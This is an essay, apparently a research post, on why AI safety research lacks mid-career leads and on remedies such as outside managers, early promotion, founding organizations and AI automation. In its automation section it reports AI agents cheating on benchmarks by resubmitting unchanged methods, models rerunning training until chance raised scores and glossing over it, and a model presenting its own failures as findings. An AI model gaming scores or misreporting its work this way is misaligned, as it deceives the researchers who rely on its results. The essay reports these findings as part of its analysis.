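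Engineering and management skills seem to transfer well. AI companies told MATS that they fill jobs putting safety methods into production mostly with their own engineers from other teams, who already know the company's systems. There is much less evidence that outsiders can quickly learn to judge which alignment failures matter, or whether an encouraging result would still hold in a more capable model. Experienced machine learning researchers are the most likely to learn this quickly, because they have already developed research taste on related problems, but nobody seems to have measured how long they take to apply it to alignment.

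Outsiders who never acquire this judgment can still partly make up for the loss of an experienced researcher. If half the time a lead spends on each team member goes to planning, coordination and personnel matters, an outside manager who took over that work would let the lead direct twice as many people. In an organization with ten such leads, a few good managers could be worth more than keeping one researcher who was about to become the eleventh.

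At present, though, the field is bad at taking in experienced outsiders. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience, in areas including technology, policy, law and operations, described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had attempted. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months. Another completed weeks of tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know about them. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for the field.

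Employers also have trouble hiring. One organization received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. A third, however, routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further. The applicants' accounts come largely from people who volunteered to discuss a frustrating experience, so they don't show how often experienced outsiders fail to get in, but they do show that a vacancy can stay open for months while plausible candidates wait. Organizations could fix this fault in hiring faster than they could train a lead.

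Recruiting people who had no previous interest in AI safety also carries a risk. A commenter on Ryan Kidd's 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter said the participant whom the workshops most obviously affected began uninterested in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later left another job to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd estimates that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni do capabilities work at the leading companies. But those alumni had applied to a safety programme, and professionals whom recruiters approach at the height of another career have shown no such commitment.

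### Promoting people sooner and founding organizations

An employer can promote someone immediately, without a search or a grant. In a field this young, many people already lead after a few years, and some do it well. Early promotion looks very attractive in the growth model, where the number of leads would grow by 17 percent a year instead of 8 if people became leads after three years instead of six.

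The new leads could train 42 percent fewer future leads a year than the original ones before growth fell back to 8 percent. So anyone who objects to early promotion only because inexperienced leads train fewer people needs to show that the drop is at least that large.

But the model only counts leads. It treats a supervisor who teaches trainees to pick unproductive questions the same as a good one if as many of their trainees stay. If early promotion produces more such supervisors, the field could have plenty of leads while its research gets worse. Employers who can't find anyone to run a team need more people they would trust with the job, and promoting people doesn't by itself add any.

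How much quality falls depends on how people acquire research taste. In the discussion under Kidd's post, Kidd and a severe critic of MATS agreed that people can often learn it on the job, though they disagreed about almost everything else. If so, holding a promising researcher back until year six wastes time, since leading a small project may be the fastest way to learn. Kidd also recalled approaching a researcher with relatively few papers and no significant mentoring experience, who became, in Kidd's view, one of the field's most influential mentors. "This is a bet I would take again," Kidd wrote. One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of how such bets turn out on average, but it shows that a fixed rule about years of experience would exclude some excellent people.

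Promoting researchers early is least risky when the new lead still has a more senior colleague to consult. A researcher in year four who supervises two people and discusses the hard decisions with an experienced colleague can make mistakes without doing much harm. When that colleague has just left, the organization has more reason to promote the researcher but is less able to support them. Early promotion therefore works better as a steady policy than as an emergency response to departures.

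Founding new organizations is a more ambitious way to produce more leaders. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founders get, so people who could do either choose research, even though a good founder creates jobs and training for many others. Kidd also blames funders for sometimes deliberately slowing the growth of young organizations, and wants more incubators and funding calls aimed at founders. Kidd admits to having a conflict of interest and to lacking evidence for many of the claims.

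Founding new organizations could add research leads where capable people are stuck, as in large organizations that can't hire because of headcount limits. A researcher there who is ready to lead could start a group elsewhere and supervise people the old employer would never have hired. The gain is even clearer if that researcher would otherwise have left the field in frustration.

Most of the objections concern judgment. One experienced commenter on Kidd's post generally advises people to work in the field before founding anything. A founder constantly has to decide what is best without a mentor to defer to, and often gets no clear sign when a decision was wrong. The commenter expected most attempts to found organizations for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) to fail. They also struggled to think of any AI safety organization that had gone well without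 a highly experienced co-founder. Another reader suggested Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as a possible exception.

Kidd replied that many small failures are normal in a healthy startup ecosystem. That is true when investors' money is the main thing at risk and customers soon reveal which products are bad. An alignment organization may have no customers for its research, and a failed one also takes a year or two of its founder's time. If the founder came from a research team, that team loses their work during that time.

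In the same discussion, Kidd accepted that strong researchers should found research organizations, and suggested that people with less research experience found training programmes, advocacy groups and product companies. If so, founding research organizations depends on the same experienced researchers who might leave. New organizations let the field make better use of those who stay, which makes each of them more valuable, but they can't replace the ones who leave.

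### Handing the work to AI

AI is the substitute with the most room to improve, and it has already taken over some of the help that experienced colleagues used to give. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers work, reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. By mid-August, coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday of human labour in the research organization. If learners can take their broken code to an agent, each lead has more time for other kinds of help and can supervise more people.

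A more radical possibility is that AI can also choose the research direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten familiar problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, they ran five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five safety benchmarks. It then looked at what had worked for the others and tried again. A method failed if it damaged the model's general abilities.

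The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. They also improved results on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. Many of them were therefore near the start of the mid-career stage. The researchers were paid $150 an hour and had up to eight hours to develop an idea, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues then started 30 fresh runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

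If these researchers were a few years from leading, and their sense of which research directions to pursue adds nothing to what an agent finds overnight, it is fair to ask what the field would lose if they left. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not improve their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

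The larger limitation is that people had already decided which ten problems mattered, which benchmarks measured them and what would count as cheating. The agents searched for methods within those limits, and a monitoring system had to exclude the 2.4 percent of attempts in which they cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Leads do this kind of searching too, so part of their work is replaceable, but they also have to decide whether the benchmark measures anything worth improving.

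Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why that second kind of decision is harder to automate. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They argue that some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and that people are systematically bad at judging the results. Examples include deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger one, combining many studies that share the same assumptions, and choosing which research directions deserve resources.

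Human feedback is a poor training signal for such tasks. It teaches an AI to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose these mistakes, but in alignment a developer might rely on a mistaken safety assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of the important judgments early on, then to act more like a funding body that assesses the output of its grants as automation advances.

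This is an argument, not an experimental result. It assumes that human leads judge the same tasks unreliably, which casts doubt on them as well. It supports keeping experienced people only if they judge better than both less experienced people and AI. Tests of open-ended research suggest that they still judge better than AI, though by a shrinking margin.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work they produced. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

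*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, in a further round in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are weaknesses in the kind of judgment that employers want from a lead.

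AI models also overstate their research results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The better result achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, then said little or nothing about it. Researchers had to check every claim, which takes the time of the experienced people AI is supposed to replace.

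AI may be better at checking than at inventing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. They produced few new ideas but checked results reliably when they could run the code. A lead spends much of their time judging whether results are correct, and agents could do much of that work, though judging whether a correct result matters is a separate problem.

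These weaknesses may all be temporary. In Schons and colleagues' 2025 work trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30 to 40 percent on the task that three consultancies completed almost perfectly. A year later OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. When a senior researcher at Epoch tried to automate the job in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October Epoch had dropped one task from its test because a model could already do it. The best average score then rose from 65 percent to about 82 percent in three weeks, although the two rounds may not have been exactly comparable. Plans based on what AI can't do in December 2026 will probably need revising within months.

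For now, AI seems to make experienced people more valuable. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones do. Senior engineers notice and correct bad design in generated code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. The employers also expected research taste and strategic judgment to become more important as AI took over routine work. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

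The shortage of leads may not worsen even if each lead becomes more valuable. If AI lets each lead direct five times as much research, the field could lose some leads and still do more work than before. It would be short of leads only if the amount of research worth doing, or the amount that needs checking, grew as fast as their capacity. That seems likely while AI models produce overstated results, and less likely once someone finds an easy and reliable way to check them.

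### How much time the field has

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fifteen months from now. If forecasts of general AI within two or three years are right, nobody who enters the field today will have time to become a lead, which takes six years in the growth model.

The table below shows how this changes the loss from a departure. It gives the average number of years a person would spend as a lead before a cut-off date, after which human leads no longer make a difference. The figures still use the model's illustrative assumptions, including a yearly exit rate of 10 percent.

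| Position today | Cut-off in 3 years | Cut-off in 6 years | Cut-off in 10 years | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already a lead | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| End of year five | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| End of year three | 0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| New entrant | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

If the cut-off is in ten years, replacing someone who leaves at the end of year five takes three entrants instead of 1.7, because each entrant has so little time left to lead. If it is in six years or less, no number of entrants is enough. Short timelines are therefore a strong reason to favour retention over training.

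Short AI timelines strengthen the case for retention most for current leads and people about to become leads. A researcher at the end of year three wouldn't become a lead within three years, so the usual argument for keeping them, that they will lead and train others, doesn't apply. They may still be well worth keeping for their current research. But a funder who expects general AI by 2029 and has money to keep only one person should usually choose the lead.

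Short timelines also undermine the claim that exits shrink the supply of leads by more than the number who leave. The additional loss is the people the departed researcher would have trained, and in the model none of them could lead for at least six years. Within three years, one departure removes at most one lead, unless it also drives colleagues out. Someone who expects short timelines can therefore consistently think that retention is urgent and that the loss of future trainees is irrelevant.

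Some substitutes can compete with retention even if timelines are short. An outside manager can be useful within months, and a promotion takes effect at once. A commenter on the August recruitment proposal observed that much of it makes most sense if AI will soon be able to improve itself, because the field might then accept lasting damage to its community in exchange for quick gains. The commenter thought this trade could be right, but that people should make it consciously. Early promotion involves a similar trade, since poor supervision does much of its harm years later.

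Assuming a fixed cut-off is also crude. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, people with good judgment will matter a great deal while developers hand research over to AI, and perhaps for some time afterwards. Human leads could then still matter years after general AI arrives.

Much of the long-run case still holds when the cut-off date is uncertain. Suppose a funder thinks that a cut-off in three years and no cut-off at all are equally likely. Replacing someone who leaves at the end of year five then takes an average of two entrants, only slightly more than the 1.7 needed without a cut-off, because nearly all of the entrants' value comes from the scenario with no cut-off, where they have time to lead.

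## The case that leavers carry their experience elsewhere

Many departures are employer exits, in which a researcher changes organizations but keeps doing alignment work. The calculations so far treat every departure as a loss to the field, but in the growth model an employer exit doesn't change the number of leads. If most departures are like this, a resignation is mainly a problem for the employer that has to fill the post, and a funder who pays to prevent it gains little for the field.

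Moves may even help, because a researcher who can't get computing time or permission to publish may get them elsewhere, and a group that leaves together may start an organization that hires others. How often this happens depends on where leavers go. OpenAI's safety staff are the best-documented group because journalists have followed their departures closely since 2024.

### Where OpenAI's safety staff went

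The most consequential departure came earlier, when Dario Amodei left his post as OpenAI's vice president of research and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. Amodei now runs the company, while other people lead its alignment research. OpenAI lost a group of experienced people, but Anthropic became another large employer of alignment researchers, so people who later fell out with OpenAI could move there without leaving the field.

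Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had jointly led Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. At Anthropic, Leike's new team worked on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), training strong models with weaker supervisors, and automating alignment research. Fortune (2024) described the job as sounding almost identical to his old one. According to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*, Anthropic also expected its existing scalable oversight researchers to report to him. The field therefore kept Leike as both a researcher and a supervisor.

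John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Fortune (2025) reported that Schulman left about six months later for the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Someone counting exits in autumn 2024 would have recorded an employer exit, but by the following spring it looked more like a field exit, unless the new job included alignment work. Early counts can also be too pessimistic. Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on superalignment, first listed xAI as the next employer in a public profile, then replaced it with a job in scalable oversight at Anthropic.

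Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. The company's stated purpose is to build safe and extremely capable AI, but outsiders can't easily tell how much time Sutskever spends supervising alignment research.

More junior people left as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of the about 30 people working on the long-term risks of general AI remained by August, a loss of nearly half in a few months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Goldman named several of those who had left but did not say where most of them went. One of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also moved to Anthropic and co-wrote the 2026 experiment that compared AI agents with 28 safety researchers. If everyone who left had found similar work elsewhere,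 the field would not have lost any of these specialists.

Johannes Heidecke's exit in July 2026 is harder to classify. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left that post to co-found Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the job as covering alignment methods and tests for dangerous capabilities. Maxwell Zeff, who broke the news in Wired, named no destination, and none seems to have become public since, so outsiders cannot tell whether Heidecke still supervises alignment research.

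OpenAI made Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams there, the interim head. Jain reports to Mia Glaese, whose job now covers both research and safety. Weng's earlier exit had also opened a senior post to someone with about three years at the company. A departure can therefore let someone else become a lead sooner, though the replacement isn't necessarily as good.

Two more people with safety leadership experience, Sandhini Agarwal and Joshua Achiam, left OpenAI the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported Agarwal's exit. Achiam had spent nearly nine years at the company. He plans to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

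Amodei, Leike, Sutskever, Schulman and Weng all stayed in AI, but only Leike's next job clearly consisted of supervising alignment research. Most of these people did take their experience with them, though some of it went into running companies or into other kinds of AI work. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Board members can influence safety decisions, but the role doesn't involve training researchers.

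These people are also prominent, so rival employers are eager to hire them and journalists like to write about them. A researcher who quietly leaves for a trading firm in year four will not appear in these articles. The press coverage is evidence that employer exits happen and can work out well, but not that they are typical.

### Who left, and whether they chose to

Some departures were not the researcher's decision. Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo resigned, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, was reportedly fired for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Gizmodo's *OpenAI staffers responsible for safety are jumping ship* instead lists Aschenbrenner among those who "quit". Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund, so this looks like an exit from the field. Better management or higher pay might prevent a resignation, but not a dismissal, because the employer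 wants the person to leave.

The resignations had different causes too. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Schulman said OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment, and Sutskever said he was confident the company would build safe general AI. A single explanation, such as lost trust in the company, fits some of these statements much better than others.

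The leavers' previous work also matters. Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024, advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for general AI. He planned to work on AI policy for the rest of his career, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. That keeps an experienced person in AI safety but doesn't add anyone to lead technical alignment work.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention because Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and said the move meant leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies Coxon as a pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, and work on it makes models more capable, so the resignation removed nobody from alignment research. Because Coxon had spent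 three years at the two companies, someone counting AI researchers who quit over safety might mistake this for the mid-career loss of an alignment researcher.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but he stayed at the company. Alarm about AI evidently leads some people to leave the companies and others to stay.

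### What a move can cost when the person stays in the field

A leader's exit can break up a team whose other members stay. When Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team. ITPro reported that its economists moved under the company's new chief economist and the rest joined other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in early 2026 the company disbanded that team, which promoted OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, and transferred its seven employees. Turnover figures would have shown no loss at the time. The team's leader, Achiam, became chief futurist and left five months later.

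Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so they may have lost little. Others may have had to drop projects that their new managers did not want. No public record compares the team's work in April 2024 with its former members' work a year later.

Leike took the research agenda to Anthropic, but a researcher who changes companies normally has to leave the old employer's code, unreleased models and unpublished results behind. The new team must rebuild what it needs, and any project that depended on the old material may stop. But Leike had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power at OpenAI and described the last months there as "sailing against the wind", according to Data Phoenix. Years of better access to computing power may outweigh a few months of rebuilding.

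Changing employers can affect how much of a researcher's work becomes public. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of general AI, and said its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one critic's account, and OpenAI told Goldman that it considered rigorous debate about risks crucial. If Kokotajlo is right, researchers may publish more after leaving such a company and less after joining one. Unpublished findings can still make the company's own models safer, but newcomers elsewhere can't learn from them.

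A researcher who joins a company may also have less time for people outside it, though some MATS mentors work at AI companies. Outside mentoring depends on whether the employer allows it and whether the researcher can offer a suitable project that isn't confidential.

### A nonprofit lead who joins a company

A hypothetical lead at a small nonprofit supervises five people, publishes all their work and brings one newcomer into the field every two years. If a company hires the lead to run an alignment team of the same size, the field still has as many leads as before.

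The first drawback of the move is disruption. If the lead and the five people left behind each lose three months of work, that adds up to 1.5 person-years of research. This is unpleasant for the nonprofit, but one successful project at the company could make up for it.

The effect on the number of future leads could be larger. With the growth model's illustrative numbers, a lead who brings in a newcomer every two years can expect to produce 2.7 later leads over a career. The table shows how this changes with how many newcomers the lead brings in at the company. The table assumes that these newcomers would not otherwise have entered the field.

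| What the lead does next | Newcomers per year | Later leads produced |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the nonprofit | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Joins a company that hires mostly experienced safety researchers | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Joins a company that lets them train more newcomers | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Leaves the field | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the field keeps the lead but loses 1.6 later leads, more than half the number it would lose in the next generation if the lead left the field altogether. In the third row, it gains 2.7 later leads. Company money makes this better outcome possible, but an employer that can afford experienced people has less reason to train beginners. Engineers who transfer from the company's other teams would also count as newcomers if they stayed in alignment.

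The effect on supply also depends on what happens to the nonprofit's remaining staff, which a count of the lead's own job changes would leave out. If the team collapses and a member at the end of year three leaves the field as a result, the field loses someone with a 73 percent chance of becoming a lead. If the most experienced member takes over successfully, the field gains a lead sooner than it otherwise would have.

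Finally, the nonprofit might have been testing the company's models or criticizing its safety claims. The lead can still do that work inside the company, probably with better access, but can no longer judge the company independently. If few other people are qualified to do so, this could be the most serious drawback of the move.

### How many people leave the field altogether

To support the argument that most losses are people leaving an employer but staying in the field, we would need to know how often mid-career researchers leave the field. That rate is the share of people in years three to eight who are working in the field at the start of a year and have left it by the end. Nobody seems to have published the two counts needed to calculate it.

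MATS's figure of about 80 percent of alumni still in the field can't be used to calculate a yearly exit rate, because it combines recent graduates with older ones and doesn't separate people who left the field from people who never entered it. The MATS alumni survey does group respondents by when they took part. In the table in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the oldest group finished its latest round in 2023, about two years before answering, and nine of its ten members worked at an AI safety organization. The share was the same among the ten respondents whose latest round was the winter of 2023–24. That round had 63 fellows, so these results mostly reflect the few who replied. The analysis is also inconsistent, since the share working at AI safety organizations ranges from 50 to 80 percent or more across rounds in its text but from 83 to 100 percent in its table.

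One difficulty is deciding who has left. In an earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, but one of them described the work as involving both alignment and pretraining. Another respondent had a postdoctoral job on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. An analyst could reasonably count either person as in the field or out of it.

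*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more programmes and also finds that 80 percent are still in the field, most of them at nonprofits. Its author used AI tools and personal judgment to classify 647 people from nine fellowships, and called the result "directional". The dataset contains only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, which the author estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. If it covers only a third, the true share still in the field could be anywhere from 27 percent, if all the other alumni have left, to 93 percent, if they have all stayed.

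Neither extreme is plausible, but the people missing from the dataset could easily differ from those in it. One reader noticed that the dataset had 218 MATS alumni when MATS reported 446, and suggested that people who leave AI may drop the fellowship from their profiles because it means little to new employers. Senior researchers may also remove it to avoid unwanted messages. The reader thought the first explanation was more likely. If so, the 80 percent figure would be too high.

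The author lists retention after one, two and three years as a question the dataset could answer. Those figures would be a clear improvement, but they would still stop at the point where fellows who were new to research reach mid-career. A fellowship is also a poor starting point for measuring experience, because some fellows arrive with a doctorate or years in industry.

A 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking, covered about 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026), 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Burnout affected 59 percent, and 52 percent said that psychological difficulties had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness.

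About 36 respondents had considered working less or leaving. If one in five of them left within a year, the whole group would shrink by 9 percent, while if one in twenty did, it would shrink by about 2 percent. We can't tell from the survey which case is closer to the truth. It combines people who wanted shorter hours with people who wanted another career, and it does not report mid-career alignment researchers separately. People who had struggled may also have been more willing to take part. The answers are a good reason to worry about how people in these fields are doing, but thoughts of leaving are common in demanding research jobs, and many people who have them stay.

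### Exit rates among scientists

Academic science has much better data. In *Quantifying attrition in science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 OECD countries who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. They included only people with at least two papers, in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. They counted a scientist as having left in the year after their last publication.

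The table combines their figures for men and women and compares them with the steady 10 percent annual exit rate in the growth model.

| Years after first publication | Still publishing, 2000 group | Still publishing, 2010 group | Remaining at a 10% annual exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% | 59% |
| 8 | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| 10 | 52% | not available | 35% |
| 19 | 32% | not available | 14% |

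Among those still publishing after three years, 29 percent of the 2000 group and 39 percent of the 2010 group had stopped by the end of year eight. These work out to annual exit rates of 6.5 and 9.5 percent, so the model's 10 percent is close to the 2010 group's rate.

Earlier work on American scientists found that people became less likely to leave as they gained experience. The 2000 group fits that pattern, with exits falling from 7.4 percent in year four to 5.8 percent in year eight. In the 2010 group, however, between 9 and 10 percent left in each of those years. Mid-career exits in science are therefore not always rarer than early ones, but these figures don't support the model's scenario in which mid-career exits double.

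Some of the later exits may be long gaps between papers, since the data end in 2022. The 2000 group's exit rate rises just before the data end, from 4.8 percent in year 15 to 7.2 percent in year 19, as we would expect if some of these people published again after 2022.

The rates also vary by subject. In the 2000 group, 28 percent of women and 29 percent of men in physics and astronomy had stopped publishing after five years. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 37 percent of women and 31 percent of men had. An average across all of science could therefore be quite different from the rate in alignment, even if the same definition of leaving suited both.

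That definition works poorly for alignment. It counts researchers as having left if they join a company's alignment team and stop publishing, but as having stayed if they switch from alignment to capabilities research and keep publishing.

Researchers who stay do not necessarily become leads, although the growth model assumes they do. In *Survivors in science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2026) studied 41,424 scientists who were still publishing two decades after they began, and they stress that this group includes both low and high performers. If the same is true of alignment, the field could keep most of its mid-career researchers and still have too few people who can direct others.

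## Does losing experienced people slow the training of new ones?

In the growth model, losses compound only if a field with fewer leads trains fewer newcomers. Nobody has tested this in alignment research, but there is evidence from the US Air Force and from universities.

### Wingmen and flight leads

In the late 1990s, the US Air Force was losing experienced pilots to the airlines. About 70 percent of pilots left when their initial service commitment ended, typically in their tenth year, and three pilots left for every two who finished training. *The Air Force Pilot Shortage*, a RAND study by Taylor, Moore and Roll (2000), examined how this affected pilots who had just arrived in fighter squadrons.

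A new fighter pilot starts as a wingman, flying under the supervision of a flight lead. Wingmen count as experienced once they have flown 500 hours in the squadron's type of aircraft, which normally takes more than two and a half years. The loss of experienced pilots slows this down in four steps:

1. Newcomers take the places of the experienced pilots who left, so a smaller share of the squadron can supervise.
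2. Nearly every training flight needs a supervisor, so each remaining flight lead has to fly more.
3. The squadron can't fly more in total, because it has a fixed number of aircraft and too few spare parts and experienced mechanics. The flight leads' extra flights therefore leave fewer for each wingman.
4. Each wingman takes longer to reach 500 hours. New pilots keep arriving in the meantime, so the experienced share falls again.

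Taylor and colleagues modelled the training needs of an F-16 squadron. To keep everyone proficient, the squadron needed an average of 13.1 flights per pilot per month when 65 percent of its pilots were experienced, and 15.7, almost 20 percent more, when only 40 percent were. Nearly all of the increase came from the experienced pilots, whose flights rose from 13 a month to about 18.

Squadrons could not fly that much, so wingmen fell behind once fewer than about 60 percent of pilots were experienced. In a squadron that averaged 17.1 hours per pilot per month, wingmen flew about an hour and a half less than the average when 50 percent of pilots were experienced, and more than three hours less when 35 percent were.

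A simple case shows the arithmetic. Let x be the number of flight leads and n the number of wingmen, and let s(x) and s(n) be the average number of flights each makes per month. If there are two wingmen for every flight lead, and every flight pairs one of each, then n = 2x and s(x) = 2·s(n). The squadron's average is

avg = [x·s(x) + n·s(n)] / (x + n) = [2x·s(n) + 2x·s(n)] / 3x = (4/3)·s(n)

Each wingman therefore flies at three quarters of the average rate and takes a third longer to become experienced. Taylor and colleagues put the time at 32 months at the average rate, so these wingmen would need almost 43. The usual first posting lasts 36 months, so a wingman would finish it more than six months before reaching 500 hours.

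The table extends this to other mixes for a squadron that averages 17 hours per pilot per month. The last column follows from the same formulas.

| Share experienced | Hours per wingman | Hours per flight lead | Months to become experienced | Newly experienced pilots a year, per 100 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 17 | 17 | 32 | 19 |
| 1/3 | 12.75 | 25.5 | 43 | 19 |
| 1/4 | 11.3 | 34 | 48 | 19 |

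As flight leads become scarcer, each wingman takes longer to become experienced, but the squadron still produces the same number of experienced pilots a year. This is because wingmen get half of all the flying in every row, however many of them share it. The total holds only while the flight leads can keep flying more. In the last row, each flight lead would have to fly more than 24 times in about 20 flying days, which is probably close to the limit. Past that point, losing a flight lead reduces the number of people the squadron can train, as the compounding argument requires.

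The quality of training may suffer earlier. New pilots lose their skills quickly when they fly too rarely, so they spend some flights relearning them. A pilot who takes four years to reach 500 hours may be worse than one who takes less than three.

The Air Force planned to send 370 new fighter pilots a year to squadrons that could not train them at the planned rate. The share of experienced pilots, initially 50 percent, would have settled at 40 to 45 percent if wingmen had progressed on schedule. When Taylor and colleagues accounted for slower training, the projected share eventually fell below 25 percent. The Air Force changed its plans before these projections could be tested.

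If squadrons could not fly more, the only certain remedy was to send them fewer new pilots, even though the Air Force was short of pilots. A less drastic option was to send 40 of the 370 new pilots to Guard and Reserve squadrons, where more than 95 percent of pilots were experienced. In the projections, this almost cancelled the effect of the slowdown. After a meeting in April 1999, Air Force leaders cut the number of new fighter pilots to 330 a year and planned to send 30 of them to the Guard and Reserve. But the projected decline returned if squadrons flew just two hours less per pilot per month than planned.

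### Relaxing the training rules

The Air Force was still short of experienced pilots more than twenty years later. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Lara, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at RAND's graduate school, traces much of the problem to the years after the Cold War, when the Air Force cut its intake from 1,500 new pilots a year to 500 and kept most of its senior pilots. By 2004 the small intakes had reached their eighth to twelfth years of service, and the Air Force had too few pilots at that stage to train the larger groups behind them. In August 2023 more than 900 trainees were waiting to start, and about a quarter of them had waited over nine months.

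The Air Force is the clearest example of a missing mid-career group later limiting training. But the gap came from low recruitment, not exits, and the Air Force had also halved its active aircraft in the 1990s, so trainees had fewer to fly. Until recently it had no way to hire experienced civilian pilots, whereas alignment organizations can recruit experienced people from machine learning.

Lara simulated five years of squadron operations, modeling each pilot individually and running each scenario 300 times with different random draws. To become flight leads, the simulated pilots had to pass courses in which every flight used at least one instructor.

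| Squadron and rules | Newly experienced pilots per year | Months to become a flight lead |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, minimum of 250 flights | 5.8 | 27 |
| F-16, no minimum | 6.1 | 26 |
| F-22, existing training | 5.0 | 30 |
| F-22, redesigned training | 6.7 | 22 |
| F-22, redesigned training and 20% more flights | 7.0 | 21 |

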